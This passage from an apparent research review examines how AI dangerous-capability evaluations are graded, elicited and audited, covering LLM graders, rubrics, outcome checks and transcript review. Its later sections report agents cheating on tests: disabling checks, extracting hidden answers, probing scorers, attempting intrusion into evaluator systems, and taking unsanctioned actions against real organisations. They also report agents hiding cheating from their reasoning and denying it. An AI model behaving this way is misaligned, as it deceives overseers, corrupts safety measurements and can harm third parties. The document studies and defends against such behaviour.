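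The study has other limits. It used school examinations marked in Traditional Chinese. No human marked the answers, so the blank and official sheets are the only evidence that the marks were right. The answers were mostly good, which left few chances to see whether a grader would accept a clever mistake. GPT-5.6 Luna is small only compared with the other models in its family, and the results don't show how much weaker a grader could be before it failed.

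### Graders that override or misread the rubric

A grader with an answer key won't necessarily follow it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen language models whether candidate answers were correct according to a reference answer. For part of the test, they replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A grader that followed its instructions would then accept the wrong answer and reject the true one.

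On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original reference answers to 49.8% with randomly chosen wrong ones, which is no better than chance. The graders did worst when the candidate answer matched the wrong reference, because they rejected it anyway.

The graders' prior knowledge seems to cause the problem. When the swapped-in reference matched the answer a grader would have given itself, the grader's accuracy hardly changed. The problem was also smaller for fast-changing facts, which models probably know less well. Size didn't help, and on one set of general-knowledge questions Qwen-2.5-32B lost more accuracy than the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference narrowed its gap on science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step widened it to 66.2.

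A grader that knows little about a subject is less likely to have learned something that conflicts with the answer key, which supports dividing an evaluation among narrow models. For example, an expert may write a biology question because the standard published advice is wrong. A grader trained on that advice could then mark down the only model that answered correctly.

Many of the random swaps were absurd, such as naming somebody who never played football as the best goalkeeper. More plausible wrong reference answers lowered GPT-4o's score by 22 points on science questions, less than half the drop from random swaps. The newer GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with random swaps, but evaluators often choose older, cheaper models as graders. Evaluators can test for this problem without knowing the subject by swapping a few reference answers and checking that the grades change to match.

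Grading is difficult in a different way when the rubric is a list of requirements and the grader must decide whether a response meets each one. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 such decisions about how well models had followed instructions. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on the easier decisions but 56.0% on the harder ones, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% and OpenAI's o3 scored 84.8%. The choice of grader mattered far more here than in the examination study.

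These figures exaggerate the problem for everyday grading, because Pan and colleagues kept only cases on which four models had at first disagreed. o3's lead is also suspect, since o3 helped decide the correct labels. People who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85%. But the choice of grader affected ordinary scores too. Three graders marked the same responses in one pass, without explaining their reasoning, and the overall scores ranged from 55% to 80%. The range narrowed to 62–74% when they checked one requirement at a time and gave reasons first.

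Mathematical proofs are harder to grade, because a proof can differ from the reference at every line and still be right, or resemble it closely and fail because of one gap. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking proofs that five models had written for 272 university problems. Seven models then marked the proofs, using rubrics that experts had refined.

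Several of these graders were too generous. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 higher than the experts did, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36 higher. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the human markers passed 67.7%. If those figures cover the same proofs, Llama 4 Maverick must have passed at least about 70% of the proofs that the human markers failed.

A laboratory plan is more like a proof than a school exam answer, because it has many steps, several approaches can work, and one mistake may ruin it. With only a rubric, a grader may still reward a plan that merely looks competent.

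### RAND's tests in biology

RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, has tested automated grading on biology that people could misuse. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eleven language models write protocols for common laboratory techniques that could help somebody make stand-ins for biological threats. An automated grader scored the protocols against rubrics. The study is now dated, as its highest-scoring models were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

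Preliminary checks suggested that the grader did as well as human experts, but Persaud and colleagues called for a more rigorous study. They also wanted clearer rubrics and a better way to handle the order of steps. A grader that only compares texts can easily misjudge the order, because a protocol can contain every step in the key and still fail if two of them are swapped.

A second RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared five ways of giving a rubric to a grader. The simplest puts the whole rubric into one prompt. In the second, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail. The third checks each item on an existing list in a separate call and adds up the results. In the fourth, a model breaks a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria. The fifth uses software called DSPy to tune the prompt automatically on synthetic examples.

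Two of their four test sets are about biology. BioTAQ, the question set from the first study, has 48 questions about designing and making bacteria that secrete superantigens, proteins that provoke an extreme immune reaction. Three biologists with doctorates had scored each answer. TwistDNA has 70 records of AI agents trying to obtain a DNA sequence from a supplier, and one of three biologists had scored each record from 0 to 6. RAND publishes neither set because the material is sensitive, and also withholds the rubrics.

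The table gives each grader's average distance from the expert score, as a fraction of the scale. An error of 0.1 on TwistDNA would be 0.6 of a point.

| Grader | BioTAQ, whole rubric | BioTAQ, item by item | TwistDNA, whole rubric | TwistDNA, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
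| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | – | – | 0.129 | – |
| People without expertise | 0.187 | – | – | – |

The study's headline result is that the whole-rubric method cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the comparison is between stronger and weaker grader models. Both had the whole rubric in one prompt, so this doesn't show a benefit from keeping the rubric in one piece. The 9 points are the gap between GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 on TwistDNA. The larger gains, of 21 to 25 points, come from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests and models' responses, where the weaker grader was an open model called Prometheus 1.

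With the same rubric, GPT-4.1 nano's error was more than three times that of GPT-4.1, so Lin's result evidently does not hold for models this weak. The graded material also differs, since an agent's record can run to tens of thousands of tokens and a school answer is short.

Prometheus is the closest model in the study to a purpose-built narrow grader, because its developers trained it specifically to evaluate text. Its error on HarmBench was 0.346, while the five general models had errors between 0.098 and 0.146. Dev and colleagues attribute this to its weak, old base model, which is from the generation of Llama 2. They didn't try Prometheus on the DNA task, because they expected it to know little biology and it can read only 4,096 tokens at once. Its specialised training did not make up for these weaknesses, though a specialised grader built on a newer model might do much better.

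An average error is also hard to interpret without a baseline. After automatic prompt tuning, four of the five graders had exactly the same error on TwistDNA, 0.188, most likely because they gave every record the same score. If so, a grader can ignore the answers and still be off by less than a fifth of the scale on average, which makes GPT-4.1 nano's error of 0.129 a poor result.

Splitting the rubric had mixed effects. Breaking a general rubric into sub-criteria raised GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench from 0.098 to 0.235 and hardly changed it on school essays. RAND did not try that method on biology. Grading item by item on BioTAQ seemed to help the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, although Dev and colleagues warn that these differences may be due to chance. On TwistDNA, every grader did worse when grading item by item.

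Pan and colleagues found the opposite for instructions, where checking one requirement per call was 7 to 12 points more accurate than checking the whole list at once. The type of rubric probably explains much of the disagreement. Pan's requirements were separate, and people had written or checked each one. In RAND's least successful version, a model wrote the sub-criteria and a program set their weights using synthetic answers. The TwistDNA score reflects how far an agent got through a task with connected steps, and a grader that looks at a single step may overlook the earlier ones.

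Item-by-item grading also helps when dividing up a biological evaluation, because no single call has to include the whole rubric. But each call still contains the full answer, so this only partly limits what the grader sees.

The last row of the table may be the most relevant to a grader with narrow knowledge. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology marked the BioTAQ answers using the same rubric, without searching the web. Their error was 0.187, close to GPT-4o mini's 0.175. GPT-4.1 did better, at 0.120, but its advantage shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders. People who could not have written the answers could evidently mark them about as well as a small language model trained on a great deal of biology.

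That comparison used three people and 48 answers. All of the answers came from Mistral-7B, a small model whose mistakes may have been easy to spot. A strong model's wrong answers will probably contain fewer obvious mistakes, and a grader's record on Mistral-7B is weak evidence of how well it would grade them.

### Why FUSE's grader can rank models but not set a threshold

In FUSE, Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade two kinds of open-ended response. In the defence test, an automated attacker presses the target model for five rounds, and a higher score means that the target resisted better. In the harm test, the target answers a technical question, and a higher score means that the answer would be more useful for causing harm.

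The harm test has no answer keys for individual questions. The grader gives up to 25 points each for completeness, ease of implementation, availability of resources, and innovation beyond what is already public. The grading instructions describe levels such as "textbook level" and "operational" in general terms, so the grader must judge on its own whether the chemistry or biology is right.

Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations and 50 answers without seeing the model's name or the grader's score. They agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm. The table compares GPT-4o-mini's scores with the experts' average. A rank correlation of 1 means GPT-4o-mini ranked the responses in the same order as the experts, and 0 means there was no relation between the two rankings.

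| Test | Rank correlation with experts | Grader's average score | Experts' average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 0.78 | 82.5 | 58.7 | +23.8 |
| Harm | 0.63 | 60.4 | 42.0 | +18.4 |

Compared with the experts, GPT-4o-mini scores both defence and harm too high. This makes the target look safer on defence but the answers look more dangerous on harm, so an evaluator can't assume that this grader errs on the side of caution.

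A ranking is still usable despite this kind of error if the order stays roughly the same, but a comparison against a fixed threshold is not. Suppose an evaluator decided in advance that an average harm score above 50 would trigger extra safeguards. For the same 50 answers, the experts' average of 42.0 would not trigger them, but the grader's average of 60.4 would.

The error varies with the answer, so subtracting 18.4 from every score would not correct it. The grader's scores were typically 31.7 points too high for answers that most experts called safe, but only 2.3 points too high for those they called unsafe. After the subtraction, a typical safe answer would still score about 13 points too high, and a typical unsafe one would score about 16 points too low. The evaluator would then be most likely to underrate the unsafe answers, which matter most.

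Jin and colleagues also fitted a curve that converts the grader's scores to the experts' scale. This is better than subtracting a constant, but the curve is based on 50 answers. They describe the grader as suitable for comparing models but not for measuring absolute risk.

A grader's bias can affect even the rankings. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of five other graders, but answers from other families only 1.4 to 2.6 points above it. The average harm scores of all twelve models lie within 8.6 points of each other, so this bias could change their order. GPT-4o-mini's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the other graders' combined ranking on harm and 0.99 on defence. Defence scores vary more widely, from 60.2 to 99.6, so a biased grader can still get the order nearly right.

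### Graders that refuse

A grader may also decline to grade. Its prompt contains the hazardous question, the target's answer and perhaps the answer key, so it may trigger the same safeguards that stop a model from answering.

In FUSE's defence test, three versions of Claude Opus returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns, which Jin and colleagues attribute to a filter that removes the text before it reaches the user. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo never returned an empty turn. A filter triggered by the text itself might also block grading, although a grading request is less provocative than the attacks in this test. The most capable graders may therefore be the hardest to use, which would push evaluators towards older models, open models they can run themselves, or special access from the developer.

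The missing grades are unlikely to be a random sample, so the grader's safeguards can make the target model look safer than it is. If 30 of 100 answers are dangerous and deserve a harm score of 90, and the other 70 are feeble and deserve 40, the true average is 55. When the grader refuses half of the dangerous answers, the average falls to 48.8 if the evaluator leaves them out, or to 41.5 if the software records each refusal as a zero.

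An evaluator can avoid this by counting failed gradings separately and sending them to another grader or a person. FUSE does the first of these for grades that its software cannot read. It handles refusals by the target less carefully. A program searches the first 500 characters of each harm answer for phrases of refusal, and any match keeps the answer from the grader. A model that apologises and then provides a full protocol therefore counts as having refused, a mistake that any human reader would catch. The program is a very narrow component, since it contains no knowledge of the subject.

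### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

An evaluator that knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the overall result. Epidemiologists do the same when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. Let π be the true share of right answers and q the share the grader marks right. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of right answers that the grader marks right. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong answers that it marks right.

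The answers marked right are a mixture of the two kinds:

q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose experts check a sample and find that the grader marks 90% of correct answers right (the TPR) and 15% of incorrect answers right (the FPR). If it then marks 45% of a new model's answers right, the corrected figure is (0.45 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 0.40. A mediocre grader can thus give a good estimate of the share of correct answers, even though nobody knows which individual grades are wrong.

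The correction works only if the two rates stay the same, and a more capable target may change them. The grader may accept more of its wrong answers because they are more convincing, and reject more of its right answers because they use methods that are not in the key. The table shows what happens if 40% of the answers are right in every case and the evaluator keeps using the old rates.

| Case | Actual TPR | Actual FPR | Share marked right, q | Corrected with the old rates |
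|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates unchanged | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| More convincing errors | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Unfamiliar right answers | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

In the second case, the evaluator would report a 12-point rise in dangerous capability when the only change was that the mistakes looked better. The third case is more worrying because the evaluator would report a fall. If both rates changed at once, the two errors could cancel out, and the final figure would not show that the grader had become less reliable.

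A poor grader also magnifies other errors, because the formula divides by the difference between the two rates. With a difference of 0.75, an error of 3 points in q becomes an error of 4 points in the corrected figure. If Llama 4 Maverick passed about 70% of the bad proofs, its difference would be at most 0.30, and the same error in q would grow to at least 10 points.

Outsiders can check such a correction only if the evaluator publishes enough about the grader. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Under this standard, evaluators who use an automated grader should describe it and explain how they validated it. To check the correction above, readers would need both error rates, rather than a single figure for agreement with experts, and the number of answers behind them. They would also need to know which model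 wrote those answers, because rates measured on an older model's answers may no longer apply.

Keeping the rates current takes expert time for each new target. If experts check 50 wrong answers and find an FPR of 0.15, the standard error of that rate is about 5 points. That error alone gives the corrected result in the example a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points. Halving this uncertainty would take 200 wrong answers. The experts would also have to read right answers to measure the TPR, and they can't tell right answers from wrong ones before reading them.

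## When can a program grade cyber and autonomy tasks without any model?

Experts have to keep rechecking a model that grades answers, because its mistakes can change from one target to the next. An outcome check, such as a program that compares a submitted flag with the real one, doesn't need this rechecking because it makes the same comparison every time. Whoever builds the task has to understand the attack, but nobody needs to while the test is running. The score is only meaningful if the builder blocked other ways of getting the result.

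### What the program compares

Tasks that end in a flag are the simplest for a program to grade. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 71 such cyber tasks. The agent works in an isolated Linux machine with tools for running commands and taking apart compiled programs. It gets a short instruction that gives the flag's format and sometimes the address of a machine to attack. An attempt ends when the agent submits the right flag or uses 2.5 million tokens, or when the record of its work grows too long for it to read at once. The agent can guess as often as it likes, which does no harm if the flag is too long to guess. AISI also looked for attempts that ended after a single message, which would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader, and found none.

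A flag is an arbitrary string, so the program's comparison requires no knowledge of security. The task's builder needed that knowledge to put the flag where only a successful attack would reach it and to make sure such an attack was possible.

For coding tasks, the program runs a suite of tests on the agent's code, like the security and functional tests in CVE-Factory, and records which ones pass. Whoever wrote the tests had to know why a particular input crashes the software, but the program can run them without that information. The test writer also had to think of the ways a repair could go wrong, because a fault that no test covers doesn't affect the score.

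Some research tasks have a measured result instead of a pass or a fail. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including the NanoGPT speedrun, in which agents look for faster ways to train a small language model. The score depends on both the training speed and the quality of the resulting model. If the original code takes 60 minutes to reach the required quality and the agent's version takes 40, the speed-up is 1.5. Without the quality requirement, an agent could stop training after one minute and claim a speed-up of 60. The task's builder therefore has to know what must not get worse, but the program can grade the result by timing the training and checking the model's quality against a threshold.

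On long tasks, a pass rate doesn't distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that barely started. A program can instead count the milestones each agent reaches. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model averaged 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack but completed the whole attack in only three attempts in ten. The task's builder has to know the whole route in advance to set the milestones, and an agent that finds a different route may lose credit for skipping steps it didn't need.

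### Getting the result without doing the task

An outcome check can be correct about the outcome and still give credit for the wrong skill. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the centre's past evaluation records for such cases. They count a model as cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. The table gives lower bounds on the share of all records in which cheating led to a successful solution.

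| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture the flag) | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up or installed a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks inside the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server with a generic attack | 4.8% |

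In CVE-Bench, the agent was supposed to exploit a particular flaw, and one sign of success was that the target server crashed. But a generic denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server without using the flaw, also crashes it. The program correctly registered the crash, but the evaluator would have wrongly inferred that the agent could exploit the flaw.

Evaluators can close many of these gaps without a model. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends restoring the tests to their original state before scoring, adding tests that the agent cannot see, and deleting files that reveal the solution. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. In cyber evaluations, it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites, because its records showed agents using the internet for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. If the restrictions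 are too tight, the test may understate what an attacker with ordinary internet access could do.

Other gaps are harder to close with a program. CAISI added a rule to CVE-Bench that an agent must use the stated flaw, so a crash caused in any other way counts as a failure. The original check didn't determine how the agent caused the crash, so it can't enforce this rule. CAISI suggests reviewing the records afterwards if violations are rare, or adding a model as a second judge if they are common, in which case a program no longer grades the task alone.

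The rates in the table are low, but they could still matter when models' scores differ by only a few points. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, points out that loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions. An evaluator could then rank a less capable model higher because it cheated more often.

Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used a language model to search the records of the institute's cyber tests and found that every model tested had tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. The models searched for solutions online, attacked machines outside the task and probed the evaluation software for the answer. Cheating did not consistently rise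 or fall with capability, which AISI attributes to differences in training. An evaluator therefore can't use a new model's capability to predict how much checking it will need.

A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The agent kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert. The outcome check would have recorded only that the agent did not find the flag, just as it would for an agent that gave up after five minutes.

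Builders therefore have to secure the scoring system as well as the task. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that in August 2026 METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI agents, found that agents in a July test seemed to be acting mainly to understand the scorer. Builders also have to contain the agents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test that July, with open internet access, in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

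### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can change a score by more than a few points. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that gave three very different results from the same set of runs. METR reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test set as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

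GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code around the model). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

| How METR counts cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
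|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take people 16 hours, and in ten attempts at them a model succeeds without cheating four times, cheats three times and fails three times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate at 16 hours is 40%, so its time horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the rate is four out of seven, or 57%, and the horizon is somewhat longer than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%. The horizon is then well beyond the longest task, and the evaluator has to estimate it by extending a curve into a range with no data.

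METR does not consider any of its three values a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The lowest value depends heavily on how METR detects cheating, because a missed case counts as a success and a false alarm counts as a failure.

The three methods also make different assumptions about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would have failed every time, and counting them as successes assumes that it would always have succeeded. Discarding them assumes that it would have done about as well as in its other runs at similar tasks. This last assumption is probably too generous, because METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching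 actions on hard tasks. If a model cheats mostly where it would otherwise fail, the true figure is closer to 11.3 hours than to 71, but METR's data aren't enough to confirm this.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and development. Although the outcome checks had produced a precise pass or fail for every run, METR had to base this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

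### Reading the transcripts

An evaluator has to read the transcript to find out why an agent passed or failed. It contains the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their outputs. In AISI's study, nine models attempted each of the 71 cyber tasks ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. AISI anonymised the models, which developers had released between February 2024 and May 2025.

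Simple counts revealed the worst fault. About 30% of the transcripts from a model labelled B4 ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were apologies for not complying. B4 usually typed the apology into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The program correctly rejected the apologies as wrong flags, so refusals were counted in the pass rate as a lack of skill. Calculating the pass rate from only the other 70% of attempts would not fix this, because the tasks B4 refused may have been easier or harder for it than the rest.

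Programs can find many tool faults in the same way. AISI's scaffold expected a tool call in every message, but three of the older models made one in fewer than 75% of their messages. AISI suspects that different prompts could have raised that rate. A program can also search for standard error messages such as "command not found", as *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests. If a tool is missing, a failure may reflect the test environment more than the agent's ability.

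Refusals are easy to find only when their wording is predictable. AISI found one stock apology in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from another model, B5. It also found usage-policy warnings in 31% of B5's transcripts. But some models stopped trying, asked the user for help or declared the task impossible. To find these cases, AISI had GPT-4.1 read one message at a time and decide whether it contained a given statement, such as that the task could not be solved with the information provided. This worked better than giving it the whole transcript. Checking 90 transcripts for one statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 would cost roughly £2,100, or less if the rest were shorter than the failed attempts in the sample.

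Dubois and colleagues had the same problem with refusals on Cybench. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those worded differently. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. Its F1 score on 400 labelled samples was 0.998, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The team still had to refine the definition of an indirect refusal, because some agents abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. A general model given one narrow question therefore seems good enough for finding refusals, although a researcher has to check what it counts as a refusal.

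Cheating is harder to classify because the same action may be allowed in one task and forbidden in another. For example, downloading a program's source code is normal security research, but downloading a published exploit for that program may defeat the purpose of the test. Dubois and colleagues note that current models show promise at finding explicit signs of cheating, but that their performance varies with the context and with how subtle the behaviour is.

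CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models read each transcript. They receive a list of known ways to cheat (with examples), the score from the outcome check, and the intended solution, which for Cybench includes working exploits. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI's published rates count the cases that averaged at least 5.

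CAISI added the scores and solutions after earlier versions of the reviewers had trouble telling from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded. Those versions also raised false alarms about legitimate solutions, particularly in capture-the-flag tasks, where builders hide flags in many ways. The reviewers became significantly more reliable once they had the solutions. As with the answer keys in the examination study, a reviewer can do better when it doesn't have to work out the answer itself. In a cyber evaluation, though, the answer is a working attack, so the evaluator has to give the reviewer hazardous material that a program checking the flag doesn't need.

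A narrower classifier can still make a useful first pass. CAISI found it helpful to start with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search or every unexpected solution, and then have people remove the false alarms. Flagging such behavior is easier than deciding whether the agent cheated, but it leaves the difficult decisions to people. For a reviewer that makes those decisions too, Dubois and colleagues recommend using the most recent and capable models and revalidating the system whenever the model changes. The AI reviewers described here are all general models doing a narrow job, so their results are not evidence that a model with little security knowledge could replace them.

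It is also hard to measure how much a reviewer misses. AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had already found, so the test can't measure how often the monitor misses the kinds of cheating that people also overlook. AISI therefore treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds. It also reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

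Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't solve the problem, because the models in AISI's study did not reliably admit to it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their private reasoning was not enough either. They often cheated without mentioning it, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. However, METR's progress report found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, which makes it likely that monitoring this reasoning would work. Both findings could be true, because searching the web for a flag takes very little reasoning, while a long and complicated plan takes a lot.

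### Research with no outcome to check

Some tests of autonomous work have no result that a program can measure. An agent that can do AI research on its own has to choose the most promising approach to a question, decide what evidence would answer it and recognise when an approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues tested these skills with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when tabular data differs from the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 of model usage and computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

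The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. A person had to fix only one bug, which was in the scaffold. A program that awarded points for milestones like these would have given both agents close to full marks, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The authors mainly criticised the agents' judgement. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". A program could confirm that the experiments ran and that the reported numbers matched the data, but it couldn't detect that the conclusion didn't follow from them. It could have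 caught that both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

AI reviewers did not fill the gap. The agents could send their drafts to another model, which saw only the paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it mixed the most serious ones in with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited those recommendations in their final reports.

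Kirgis and colleagues say they can't determine how accurate the AI reviews were. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. To measure accuracy, an evaluator would also need agent-written papers that experts had judged to be good.

Ordinary peer review would be a weak standard for such a test. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The original authors know their question far better than a typical reviewer, but they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study covers only two papers because each review takes days. A repeat of one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold led to similar failures.

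Results are very different on research tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues cite reports of agents beating human baselines at speeding up the training of small models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. Which result matters more for safety depends on how much of AI development requires open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues don't know. If most progress comes from improving scores on well-defined measures, outcome checks already cover much of the dangerous capability. If it depends on choosing the right questions and abandoning bad ideas, an evaluator who uses only those checks will overestimate how close an agent is to doing the work alone.

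## Can a narrow or weaker model bring out a stronger model's full ability?

A test score depends on elicitation as much as on grading. Elicitation ranges from rewording a prompt to training the model further. A program with no knowledge of the subject can do part of this work by trying many options and keeping the one that scores highest. But a person or a model has to generate the options first, and a weak model may not generate the ones that would bring out a strong model's full ability.

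### The best score over everything tried

Evaluators treat a measured score as a lower bound on what the model can do. Let C be all the set-ups they tried, each a combination of prompt, tools, scaffold, number of attempts and further training. If s(c) is the score with set-up c, then

measured score = the maximum of s(c) over all c in C

Trying another set-up can raise this figure but never lower it. The model's full ability is the maximum over every possible set-up, and nobody can try them all.

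The measured score can also be too high, for example when the model cheats or the evaluator picks a lucky result. Suppose the model's true success rate is 50% with each of 20 prompts. On a test of 100 questions, each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. Evaluators therefore tune on one set of questions, the validation set, and score the model on another.

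AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several ways to improve a model's performance without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The table adds fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and shows how far a program could automate each method.

| Method | What a program can search over | What the search still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wordings and worked examples | Ideas for new wordings |
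| Tools | Which tools to allow | Somebody to notice that a tool is missing or broken |
| Repeated sampling | Number of attempts | A way to pick out the successful attempt |
| Scaffold | Order of steps, memory, retries, several copies of the model | A diagnosis of why attempts fail |
| Fine-tuning | Training settings | Correct answers or graded attempts |

All of these searches need a reliable score. With repeated sampling, for example, a model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the goal is a flag in a cyber task, a program can check which attempt succeeded, but if the attempts are laboratory protocols, somebody has to recognise the one that works. An attacker has the same problem, so 65% overstates the danger if the attacker can't tell which protocol works.

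Failed elicitation is dangerous because it makes a capable model look safe. A score of 10% may mean that the model can't do the task or that the prompt was bad, and the score alone doesn't show which. If the evaluator concludes that the model is safe, the developer may release it with light safeguards, and somebody else may later find a set-up that brings out the dangerous ability.

AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. In its protocol, it asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and report both negative and positive results. AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers who differ in technical skill, expertise and computing power. A weak elicitor could help here by showing what an unskilled attacker with a small model might achieve, which is different from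 the target's full ability.

### How much the scaffold changes the score

According to research that AISI cites, good elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as using five to twenty times as much training compute. A badly elicited model could therefore perform like one trained with as little as a twentieth of the compute.

In an older example, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Given a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages, it solved about 33% of the tasks. The same model solved 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. A safety threshold of 50% would fall between these two scores. The top scaffolds typically had more computing power for each task and prompts written for particular stages, such as isolating the bug.

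Pimpale and colleagues forecast a smaller gap on the cyber benchmark Cybench, of 11 points rather than 33. They thought this was probably because people had put much less effort into eliciting performance on Cybench. A small gap between a simple scaffold and the best known one can therefore mean that people have put little effort into finding better scaffolds.

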